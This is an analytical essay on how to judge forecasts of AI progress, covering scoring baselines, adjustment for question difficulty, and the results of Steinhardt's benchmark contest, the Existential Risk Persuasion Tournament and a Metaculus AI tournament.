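How good a forecast looks depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. Metaculus uses a flat forecast, which treats every permitted answer as equally likely, and calls this baseline "pretty easy to beat". But the share of questions on which people beat it can make good forecasts look poor. Prieto found that about 70% of the tournament forecasts did better than a flat forecast. Muehlbacher replied that even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a flat one only two times in three, because one of the rarer totals comes up the rest of the time.

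A tougher test for a benchmark forecast is to compare it with one that assumes scores will stay the same or keep rising at last year's rate. Gneiting and colleagues built a "no change" forecast for wind speed by adding the rule's recent errors to the latest reading, which gave them a full distribution to score. An analyst could do the same with the trend on a benchmark, but she should choose the rule before the results are in, because it is easy to find a trend line that fits them afterwards.

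### Why raw scores from two rounds can't be compared

In late 2019 and early 2020, before the tournament that Prieto analysed, Metaculus ran another set of AI questions. On questions with numerical answers, forecasters averaged a log score of 1.766 in the first set and 0.701 in the tournament, where higher is better. A mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered the first set, and its average comes from only 11 questions. The drop could reflect harder questions or different people, and we can't tell which from the averages alone.

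A change in question difficulty alone can change scores a lot. If one round consists of events with a 50% chance and the next of events with a 90% chance, a perfect forecaster's Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09 although she has learned nothing. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) estimates that, in forecasts by seven AI models, differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores and differences between models for 0.5%. The paper cautions against treating these shares as universal, and people probably differ from one another more than those models did.

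Participants can also make a round easier by choosing their questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) does best to skip every question with a probability between p and 1 − p. For example, a forecaster with an average of 0.16 should skip anything between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the exact probability. If people learn this trick after the first round, their scores will improve even if their forecasting doesn't.

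The time between forecast and result matters too. Muehlbacher objected to comparing AI questions with others by the last forecast before each question closed, because many AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved. Prieto found no relationship between this gap and the log score within the tournament, which is some reassurance about his data but doesn't make forecasts made a week before the result comparable with those made a year before.

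For numerical questions, the log score also depends on the units and the permitted range. The forecast that scored −14.0 above would score −9.4 if the forecaster had used fractions instead of percentages. Scoring relative to a flat forecast removes the dependence on units, but the result then depends on the range. If the organiser doubles the range, the flat forecast's probability density halves, and an unchanged forecast scores 0.69 higher.

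The group of forecasters may also change. If those who did badly in the first round drop out, the average score improves without anyone getting better at forecasting. People in the second round may also have a longer history of benchmark scores or a more accurate figure for the current record, which would improve their forecasts even if they had learned nothing from earlier errors.

### Adjusting for difficulty

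The simplest adjustment is to compare people only with others who answered the same question. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) subtracts the average Brier score on a question from each person's score, then divides by the spread of scores. Metaculus's Peer score similarly compares the log of a person's probability with the average log for everyone else. For questions with numerical answers in different units, *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) divides a forecaster's error by the typical error on the question.

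ForecastBench, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, built to compare AI systems with people, has a harder task because its participants answer different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes its adjustment:

Adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For some questions, the difficulty is the squared error of a prediction market's price. If the price is 30% and the event happens, the difficulty is 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% has a poor raw score of 0.36 but did 0.13 better than the market. For other questions, the organisers estimate the difficulty by assuming that every score is the sum of one amount for the forecaster and another for the question, and finding the amounts that best fit all the scores.

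This works only if the sets of questions overlap. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, an AI model, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the two can be compared only through other models that shared questions with each. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes the same objection. The company has an interest in how superforecasters rank, but the benchmark's developers agree on this point.

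A more serious weakness for anyone studying learning is that these adjustments can hide improvement shared by every forecaster. If all forecasters improve by the same amount between two rounds with entirely different questions, their relative scores stay the same, and the statistical model can account for the lower errors just as well by treating the second set of questions as easier. To distinguish improvement from easier questions, an analyst needs a forecasting method that is used in both rounds and doesn't learn between them. A fixed trend rule would do. An AI model that nobody updates might also work, although its knowledge would be a year older in the second round.

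### A design that would isolate learning

The best design would follow the same people through at least two rounds and count only those who finished every round. They would all answer every question, and the questions would be of the same kind, such as the best score on a benchmark with plenty of room left to improve. Everyone would forecast on the same day, with the same background information and the same time until the answer. ForecastBench already does much of this. It generates many of its questions from templates, sets fixed intervals between forecast and answer, starting at seven days, and has people and AI systems submit by the same date.

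The organisers would also score a baseline in each round and withhold personal scores and outcome percentiles from a randomly chosen group of forecasters. This group could still follow news about AI, so the experiment would measure what people gain from seeing their own errors, beyond what they learn by following the field.

Suppose both groups have an average CRPS of 14 points in the first round and the trend rule has 12. In the second round, the group with feedback scores 9, the group without it scores 11 and the rule scores 10. The group with feedback improved by five points and the other group by three, so feedback accounts for about two points of the improvement. Without the comparison group, a study would have attributed all five to feedback. The trend rule's score also improved by two points, although the rule itself did not change, which suggests that much of the gain in the group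 without feedback came from easier questions.

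## The benchmark contest of 2021 and its second year

The MATH forecast of 12.7% came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, and his research group opened in August 2021. Participants predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. When the first results came in, Steinhardt published the errors and made his own forecasts for the following year. This is probably the closest thing AI forecasting has to a record of predictions before and after feedback, although it covers few questions and some of the forecasters were different in the second year.

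### The contest

The MATH benchmark tested language models on competition mathematics, and MMLU tested them on multiple-choice exams in many subjects. Something Something v2 tested whether AI can recognise what is happening in a video. The fourth benchmark measured how many images from CIFAR-10, a standard set, a system still classifies correctly after someone has altered them to fool it.

Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes spread over its four dates, with more money for the later ones. Between 60 and 70 people took part in each, so the average payment was about $80 per benchmark, or $20 per forecast. Participants entered a probability curve, but the interface offered few shapes and limited the width on some questions. Eli Lifland, a participant, complained that competing for a fixed pot of money discouraged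 people from sharing their reasoning, and the question pages had very little discussion.

### The first results

| Benchmark | Combined forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the combined forecast's 90% range. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more this way about one time in 20. But language models set both records, so the two misses may have had the same cause.

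The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. AI nearly reached the 2025 figure in the first year. The forecasters were still more accurate than a forecast of no change. The MATH record was 6.9% when the contest opened, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 43 points. Lifland put the MMLU record at 49.8%, so the same forecast for MMLU would have missed by about 18 points.

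The MATH jump came from Minerva, a system whose score Google published on the day of the deadline. Google started with a large general-purpose language model and trained it further on mathematical and technical writing. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step before answering. It also solved each problem many times and gave the most common answer, which added almost 17 points. This helps because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so correct answers tend to agree.

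The old record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Minerva had 540 billion. Forecasters who started from 6.9% were extrapolating from a weak model, and hardly anyone had yet tried a strong one on MATH. A commenter argued afterwards that this should have made their forecasts much wider. The record on an earlier language benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. He thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted that he hadn't said so in advance.

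Lifland largely accepted this criticism. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022* (Lifland, 2022), he says that he gave too little weight to how fast scores on new language benchmarks usually rise, and that he underestimated how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had drawn them to the field. These lessons are about AI as well as about how wide to make an interval.

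He had finished 70th of 146 forecasters, slightly above average, despite missing badly on two questions. His rank barely reflected those misses because the crowd had done badly on the same questions, so he could see them only by comparing his forecasts with the actual scores.

### Low pay, a poor interface or weak forecasters

The forecasters may have done badly because $20 wasn't enough to make them try, because the interface forced them to look too confident, or because they weren't very good. Steinhardt could check these explanations against two other forecasts.

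Lifland, who ranked near the top of several forecasting platforms, had published his contest forecasts with his reasoning. He was more pessimistic than the crowd about both MATH and MMLU. The interface limited how wide a forecast could be, but that didn't cause his miss on MATH, because he hadn't used the full width. He would have made the upper tail longer if the interface had allowed a more complicated curve, but he thought there was a 90% chance that the actual result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU he had reached the width limit, and had written in his notes, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is standard deviation). He thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if he had been free to choose the width.

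Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. They used a different tool that accepted any curve, and gave the MATH record only about a one-in-four chance of being above 50.3% in 2026. They gave no forecast for 2022, but a record can only rise, so they would presumably have thought 50.3% much less likely by then.

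The two checks may not be independent, because Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists Lifland as a member. Still, neither low pay nor the interface can explain why Samotsvety expected such slow progress on MATH, though the interface may still partly explain the errors on MMLU. Steinhardt later wrote that the Hypermind forecasters seemed not especially good at AI questions, or weren't trying hard enough, but that the better forecasters he consulted were surprised too.

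### Would AI researchers have done worse?

Steinhardt suspected that the median machine-learning researcher would have missed by even more. His main evidence was his own astonishment at the contest's forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025. He wrote that he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. He also believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, and some of his students thought the difference was large. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

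This evidence is thin. Steinhardt did not write down a probability distribution in 2021, and we have only his impression of what his colleagues thought. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reports finding no similar advance predictions from other researchers. It does quote the paper that introduced MATH, which says that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that, if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms. This is a conditional claim rather than a forecast of slow progress, and step-by-step reasoning and voting, which could both count as better algorithms, arrived within 18 months.

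A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt was more optimistic about experts. By then some had made formal forecasts about the same benchmarks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and he judged they were doing better than the superforecasters there. He suggested that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while experts in the tournament were asked for numbers and offered a small reward for accuracy. The experts who agree to make forecasts may also be better at it than those who don't. His 2021 comparison therefore wasn't a fair test of who knew more, because it set researchers' casual remarks against other people's paid forecasts.

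### Steinhardt's forecasts for the second year

Steinhardt thought researchers should start recording their predictions, and on 17 July 2022 he recorded his own for June 2023. According to *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), he and his research group spent an hour on them, listing considerations, looking up facts, making forecasts, discussing them and revising.

For MATH, he first extended the trend of about 2.9 points a month, which would take the record to 85.1% in another year. But other benchmarks had usually slowed down after a big early jump, so he guessed that progress would be 60% as fast, which gave a forecast of 71%.

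He then listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated what each would add. He thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine and 28 was possible. His median was 21 points, which again gave about 71%. The group also looked at Minerva's mistakes and estimated that about 30% were simple calculation errors. Fixing those alone would add about 15 points.

All this assumed that somebody would publish a better system within the year, so he estimated the chance that nobody would. He counted six major language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at a steady rate, the chance of none in a year is:

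P(no papers) = e^(−1.7) ≈ 18%

For papers specifically about mathematics, he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of a year with none. If the two were unrelated, the chance of a year with neither would be 18% × 33%, or 6%. He thought quiet years for one were likely to be quiet for the other, so he settled on a 12% chance of no significant progress.

He also noted that he had underestimated progress before and should perhaps adjust upwards. His first median was 71%. The Metaculus community was at 74%, so he raised it to 73%, with a 10th percentile of 55% and a 90th percentile of 90%.

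DeepMind's Chinchilla held the MMLU record, at 67.5%. On the science and mathematics questions, which cover a third of the test's subjects, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. A model that combined both strengths would gain (75.0 − 54.9) / 3, or 6.7 points, and score 74.2%. Steinhardt thought there was a 65% chance that someone would build one. Scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and he expected them to rise at 75% of that speed, or 10.8 points over the year. Adding this to 74.2% gave 85%. A more cautious estimate gave 79%, and he settled on a median of 82%.

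He may have counted some progress twice. Past progress had presumably come partly from combining good ideas, so the trend already included some of the 6.7 points. Adding 10.8 points to the actual record gives only 78%, but the more generous calculation turned out to be closer.

### How the second year turned out

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Record in July 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Trend continues at full speed | 85.1% | 81.9% |
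| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Result, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Both were well inside his range, though he had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and too little on MMLU. The Metaculus forecasts were similar to his but a little more optimistic, and Steinhardt judged that they did slightly better overall. The two successes aren't independent, because he had seen the Metaculus forecast for MATH and moved his own towards it.

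He also had the final say on ambiguous MATH results, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy" for someone making a forecast. The one awkward ruling disqualified a system that scored about ten points higher, but it hardly matters, because counting that system would have put the result between his 60th and 70th percentiles.

The trend row in the table is a tougher comparison. On MMLU, extending the trend from the current record would have missed by 4.5 points, and Steinhardt missed by 4.4. On MATH, the trend would have missed by 15.5 points, and he missed by 3.4. His advantage on MATH came from expecting progress to slow to 60% of its earlier speed, and it slowed to about 55%. He also expected a slowdown on MMLU, but progress there sped up.

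Hypermind's MATH forecast was good. The result fell within its fairly narrow predicted range, and Steinhardt thought the forecast scored better than his own. But the MMLU result was far outside the predicted distribution for the second year running. Steinhardt had publicly called the 72.5% median too low four weeks before the 14 August deadline for forecasters to change their answers. By October, a Google model had reached 75.2%.

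Judging by their median forecast, Hypermind's forecasters anticipated 13% of the rise in the MATH record in the first year (5.8 points out of 43.4) and 72% in the second (13.8 out of 19.3). On MMLU, the share fell from 41% to 26%. If the forecasters had learned that AI tends to progress faster than they expect, both shares should have risen. Instead, they seem to have corrected their view of MATH in response to the Minerva result and left their view of MMLU mostly unchanged.

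A reader who had entered the contest asked whether Hypermind's figures for 2023 included first-year forecasts that people had never updated. If they did, some of the apparent failure to learn came from forecasters who had stopped taking part. The same reader thought the traders on Hypermind were less informed than those elsewhere. He also recalled that the site displayed the current record next to the question, which might have kept forecasts close to it.

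### Right for the right reasons?

A forecaster can get the right number by luck, or because two mistakes cancel out. Steinhardt had published his reasoning as well as his percentiles, so he could check whether scores had risen for the reasons he gave. His estimates for MATH, in percentage points, were:

| Source of improvement | Predicted gain (2022) | Estimated gain (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose among answers | 8, up to 25 | none that counted |
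| More training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
| A better balance of model size and training data | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More general training data | not listed | 2 |

The record and the disqualified system both came from an OpenAI paper that used GPT-4. The disqualified system had a better way to choose among answers, so almost everything on Steinhardt's list happened in some form.

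He found two oversights. He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more data, which improves them further. He had also assumed that each new system would be at least as good as the last in every respect. But GPT-4's extra training on mathematics used only 1.5 billion tokens (pieces of text), while Minerva's used 26 billion.

Steinhardt was only partly right about step-by-step reasoning. He had been thinking mostly of better ways to prompt a finished model, but the researchers in the OpenAI paper had GPT-4 write solutions, kept those with correct answers and trained the model on them. They did this only to make its solutions easier to split into steps. Steinhardt thinks the training also made the model more accurate, because a similar method had raised scores on an easier mathematics test from 74% to 82%.

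He makes clear that the last column of the table is guesswork. He had no experiments that separated the effects, and OpenAI had said little about how it trained GPT-4. He also chose the figures knowing the total they had to explain, so it isn't surprising that they roughly add up. The check is more useful for finding omissions than for confirming his estimates. He left general training data off his list, for example, but we don't know that it was worth two points.

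His reasoning about MMLU was simpler and mostly right. He had predicted that the gains would come from general improvements in language models rather than from work aimed at the test, and GPT-4 set the record without special training for the test. He had also expected better step-by-step prompting to help. Such methods existed, but GPT-4's result didn't use them. He had given only a 20% chance to a significant advance in systems that look up information, and GPT-4's result didn't rely on one.

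He drew several lessons for his next forecast. A new model can be worse than the old one in some ways, and training data can improve along with model size. Companies may use tricks they don't report, and an obvious improvement may go unused because nobody has got round to it. Few of these lessons would have been visible in a score, and a forecaster who knew only that her results had come in at the 41st and 66th percentiles would probably have changed nothing.

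### How much the second year says about practice

Steinhardt expected more of AI after the first results than before them, and his new expectations were good. But he hadn't made a numerical forecast in 2021, so there is no earlier score to compare with his later one. The second time, he also had an hour with his research group, a detailed paper about Minerva and a Metaculus forecast to consult. Any of these could have helped as much as seeing his earlier error.

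Two results are too few to show that Steinhardt had become well calibrated. Both were close to his median, which is also what we would expect if his intervals were too wide. Steinhardt acknowledges the small number but says that his reasoning also held up. This adds some evidence, since he had made about ten separate claims about how progress would happen and could check most of them.

MATH was also easier to forecast in the second year. A forecast of no change would have missed by 19 points, compared with 43 in the first year. MMLU was about as hard both times by this measure, with misses of 19 and 18 points, and the Hypermind median did slightly worse on it in the second year.

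The 2023 review covers only MATH and MMLU, so it leaves out the altered-image test, the benchmark on which forecasters had expected too much progress. Someone who simply raised every forecast after June 2022 would have looked wiser on those two benchmarks. The altered-image test could have shown whether forecasters had learned which kinds of progress were fast or had only become more optimistic about AI in general.

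### The forecasts for 2024 and 2025

Steinhardt doesn't seem to have published a review of the 2024 or 2025 results, but we can still check the MATH forecast for June 2025. The contest's median was 52%, with a range of about 40% to 60%, which the interface may have made too narrow. By 1 January 2025, the record was already 94.8%, according to Barnett's Metaculus question. The 2021 forecast was therefore at least 42.8 points too low, an even larger miss than in the first year.

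By July 2022, just after Minerva came out, the Metaculus median forecast for June 2025 was 88%, about seven points below the January 2025 record. The 2021 contest forecast for the same benchmark and date, made less than a year earlier, was off by about six times as much.

Much of that improvement must have come from knowing about Minerva. The record was already 50.3%, so even a novice forecaster would have seen that 52% by 2025 was too low. The Metaculus forecasters still had to judge how quickly models would solve the remaining problems, and they did that well, although it helped that scores can't go above 100%. Most of them had not been Hypermind contestants, so their success doesn't show that the people who made the original error had learned from it.

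## Forecasts of 2022 settled by 2025: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. AI experts and superforecasters both answered questions about MATH and MMLU, along with questions on subjects far from AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved.

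### How the tournament worked

The organisers mainly wanted to know how likely people think it is that AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change will cause a catastrophe. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) describes how the project began. When COVID-19 arrived, some people claimed to have predicted it, but Karger, one of the organisers, and Tetlock couldn't find a systematic survey of what a large group thought about such risks. They spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "risk from AI" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction.

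They also asked about 2024 and 2030, partly to find out whether people who are accurate about the near future hold different views about the far future. So far, the institute has found almost no correlation. There were 59 questions, though the institute also gives a total of 172, presumably because it counts each date separately.

Eighty of the participants were superforecasters and 89 were experts in AI or one of the other fields. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), each person first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters into groups with other superforecasters, and experts into groups with other experts, to discuss the questions. Next they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate and another set of forecasts. In a fourth stage, participants could revise their forecasts again until 31 October.

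The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions, to be paid after those dates. They couldn't do the same for 2100, so on long-run questions they rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers. They also offered prizes for good written explanations, since one aim was to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* expresses doubt that incentives could do much to improve forecasts of very low probabilities. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.4%, and experts at 3%. If AI causes no extinction, the Brier scores for the two forecasts differ by less than 0.001. Incentives should have worked better on benchmark questions, where a careful forecast could get a clearly better score within a few years.

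### Four results in AI

The Forecasting Research Institute published its report on the forecasts' accuracy in September 2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. One question was about QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long passages of text. Another was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

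| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the experts came closer on every question. On average, the experts assigned a probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, while superforecasters assigned 9.7%.

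Participants gave these percentages indirectly. For a benchmark, each person gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of their forecast. An analyst can draw a curve through the five points to find the probability of a score at least as high as the actual result. The probability of any exact score is close to zero, so the natural choice is to use the probability of that score or higher.

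As an invented example, suppose someone's five numbers for MATH were 45, 65, 80, 88 and 95, and the result was 90. That is two-sevenths of the way from 88 to 95, so linear interpolation puts about 81% of the probability below 90 and 19% at or above it.

The analyst has to guess the shape of the curve beyond the outermost points. This matters for the Olympiad question, which asked for a year. If a forecaster's 5th percentile was 2027, she gave less than 5% to a gold by mid-2025, but the analyst could estimate 4% or 1% depending on how they draw the tail.

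The percentages also depend on how analysts combine people's answers. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in*, the AI experts' combined forecast gave a 5% chance of a score above 95% on MATH in 2024. Barnett's Metaculus question resolved at 94.8%. If the institute had used that score and taken the probability from the combined forecast, it would have got slightly over 5%, not 21.4%. The tournament's rules may have produced a lower score, or the analysts may have averaged individual probabilities, which lets a few high answers raise the figure. The gap between the groups is probably more reliable than either group's percentage.

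The Olympiad result deserves less weight than one would give it from the 2.3% alone, because the question was when AI would win gold, and it could be settled by 2025 only if AI won early. The MATH and MMLU questions had a fixed date, so they would have counted whether progress was fast or slow. Without the Olympiad, the averages are 30.0% for experts and 12.2% for superforecasters, so the pattern is the same.

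If the three benchmark results were independent, and the percentages are chances of the actual score or higher, a well-calibrated forecaster would get surprises as large as the superforecasters' about 4% of the time, and as large as the experts' about 28% of the time. Bad luck could therefore easily explain the experts' surprises. But all three benchmarks test language models, so the results probably weren't independent, and luck is a somewhat better explanation for both groups than these figures suggest.

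### The other questions

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

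The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have understood their subject better. But people who choose to work on a technology may also tend to expect more of it, and AI may have been the field where higher expectations happened to be more accurate. The experts also weren't a random sample of their professions. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

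Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

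Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Forecasters can do well on such questions by predicting little or no change.

On MATH, that approach would have failed. Extended in a straight line, the trend that Steinhardt measured in July 2022 would have reached the maximum of 100% by the end of 2023. That is about five points above Barnett's figure for the start of 2025, while the AI experts' median forecast for 2024, about 80%, is about 15 points below it. Extending the trend, which requires no knowledge of AI, would therefore have been more accurate here than the experts' forecast. But the line reached the ceiling a year early, so this result doesn't show that straight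 lines are a good way to forecast benchmarks.

Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that these medians beat a forecast of "no change", but they didn't beat the trend rule. A median cancels errors that point in different directions, so it can't help much when nearly everyone underestimates AI progress.

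### What changed between the stages

Participants could not receive scores on the 2024 questions during the tournament, but Google announced a very relevant result, Minerva's score on MATH, close to the deadline for first-stage forecasts. The 95th percentile of the superforecasters' first-stage forecast for 2024 was 55%, less than five points above Minerva's score. Steinhardt allows that some of them may have run out of time, but he still thinks the number shows poor intuitions. The AI experts gave much higher forecasts at this stage, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva in time.

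The superforecasters initially gave less than a 5% chance to any score above 55%. By the final stage they had revised upwards, and gave a 9.3% chance to the actual result. At least one forecaster knew about the first results of Steinhardt's contest, and wrote in a rationale: "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!"

Such a warning gives the direction in which to adjust a forecast but not the amount. Someone who expected 60% could raise her forecast to 70% and think she had followed the advice. Steinhardt had studied the earlier error closely, yet his median for MATH in 2024 was almost the same as the AI experts'. His forecast differed mainly in its upper tail, with a 95th percentile of 97.5% against their 95%. He attributes this difference to having practised calibration more. Such a warning may be most useful as a reason to allow for larger surprises.

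Forecasters may also have updated on a specific result without concluding that they were underestimating progress more generally. Once they knew about Minerva, they had to raise their forecasts for MATH. MMLU scores made no such jump that summer, and superforecasters gave only a 7.2% probability to the MMLU result that occurred, even though forecasters in the 2021 contest had underestimated MMLU as well. Hypermind's forecasters seem to have done much the same in their second year.

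According to one superforecaster, many participants in the tournament suspected that recent AI progress was the same hype that had led to disappointment before. This was an understandable view for someone who got their AI news from headlines, and similar caution was right about most of the tournament's other subjects. The participants did not yet have scores showing that AI was the exception.

Effort was probably a problem too. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more, which the same superforecaster thought spread the debate too thinly. Another participant recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. A group's median also changes only when someone's forecast crosses it. If the people who take a warning seriously already expect fast progress, raising their forecasts won't change the median.

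Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's forecasts on the catastrophe questions. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to embarrass them. On MATH, a published score led the superforecasters to change their forecasts within about three months. A benchmark forecast is a much easier belief to give up than a forecast about catastrophe, so the difference may not mean that results persuade people and arguments don't.

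### Whether a three-year gap is too long

Three months before the tournament began, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) listed slow feedback on accuracy among the obstacles to forecasting catastrophes. The tournament's questions about 2024 were meant to give quick feedback, but participants waited almost three years for the report, compared with about three months for a typical question in the Good Judgment Project.

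By September 2025, anyone who followed AI already knew that language models had improved faster than most people expected in 2022. The report added measurements of how far off each group was, and of how the groups compared with each other and with simple rules that many forecasters might have expected to beat. The measurements are useful for understanding forecasters, but they came too late to improve forecasts of MATH, which was already saturated, so forecasters could apply the lesson only to other benchmarks.

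A long gap between a forecast and its outcome matters less when people have written down their reasons. The tournament asked for written rationales, so participants can check their reasoning, as Steinhardt did, without relying on memories that three years of AI news has probably altered.

Forecasters can also get provisional feedback before a question resolves by comparing their forecasts with newer ones. In August 2023, Steinhardt compared the tournament's forecasts with what Metaculus users then expected for 2024. The Metaculus forecast implied a chance of about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU that the result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile. For the AI experts' 95th percentile, the chances were about 15% and 30%. Each group's own forecast had put the chance at 5%. Newer forecasts can also be wrong, so this feedback is weaker than an actual outcome. But the comparison correctly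 indicated, two years before the institute's report, that both groups' forecasts were probably too low, especially the superforecasters'.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and recording how accurate different types of forecaster are. That range seems about right for benchmarks, which saturate quickly. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's 2024 questions were just outside it for people who made their last revisions in October 2022, and the feedback came well outside it because the report took longer still to appear.

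The next group of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. These results will test the 2022 forecasts over a longer period, but participants haven't been able to revise their forecasts since October 2022. The institute would have to ask the same people new questions to find out whether they learned anything from the results so far.

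## Errors on benchmarks and errors on effects in the world

Forecasters underestimated AI in the contests on MATH and MMLU. Many forecasts are about other things, such as the price of computing power, the revenue of AI companies or how much the public worries about AI. Errors on those questions have been less consistent, and some forecasters expected too much.

### Four subjects in the Metaculus tournament

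Open Philanthropy commissioned the questions for the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament in 2019. The questions had time horizons from six months to more than six years and carried prize money. Prieto grouped them into four subjects and looked for bias in the 69 that had resolved by June 2023.

| Subject | Example | What forecasters expected |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a test of language or image recognition | Too little progress |
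| Computing power | Calculations per dollar from the best graphics chip | Too much progress |
| Research papers | New papers in one branch of machine learning by a given date | Too many |
| Economic indicators | Stock-market value of certain technology companies | Slightly too much, perhaps by chance |

These errors partly cancelled out, so there was no overall bias. For each subject, Prieto calculated the average outcome percentile, which should be about 50 if forecasts are unbiased, and a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages that fit the data. The interval for benchmarks did not overlap those for computing power or research papers, and it overlapped the one for economic indicators by only two percentage points. He also ran a regression comparing each other subject with benchmarks. Chance alone would produce differences as large as those he found less than 1% of the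 time.

The economic forecasts taken alone were consistent with no bias. Their average was slightly below 50, which could easily be due to chance, but it was clearly lower than the average for benchmarks. So Prieto has good evidence that forecasters were more pessimistic about benchmarks than about the other subjects, but little evidence that they overestimated AI's economic effects.

He also doubted that some of the indicators had much to do with AI. One group of questions was about the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Some of the fastest don't have graphics chips, the hardware that AI developers rely on. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. The largest errors on computing power came from a rise in chip prices, probably caused by pandemic shortages and demand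 from cryptocurrency miners. Forecasters who missed that rise were wrong about supply chains, which gave them no reason to expect less of AI.

Prieto thought the results were consistent with AI advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects in the world lag behind. But most of the questions came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when there was little commercial effect to forecast. OpenAI reportedly earned just $28 million in 2022 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*).

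### The survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey, which closed in January 2025, had a more direct economic question. Respondents forecast the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025.

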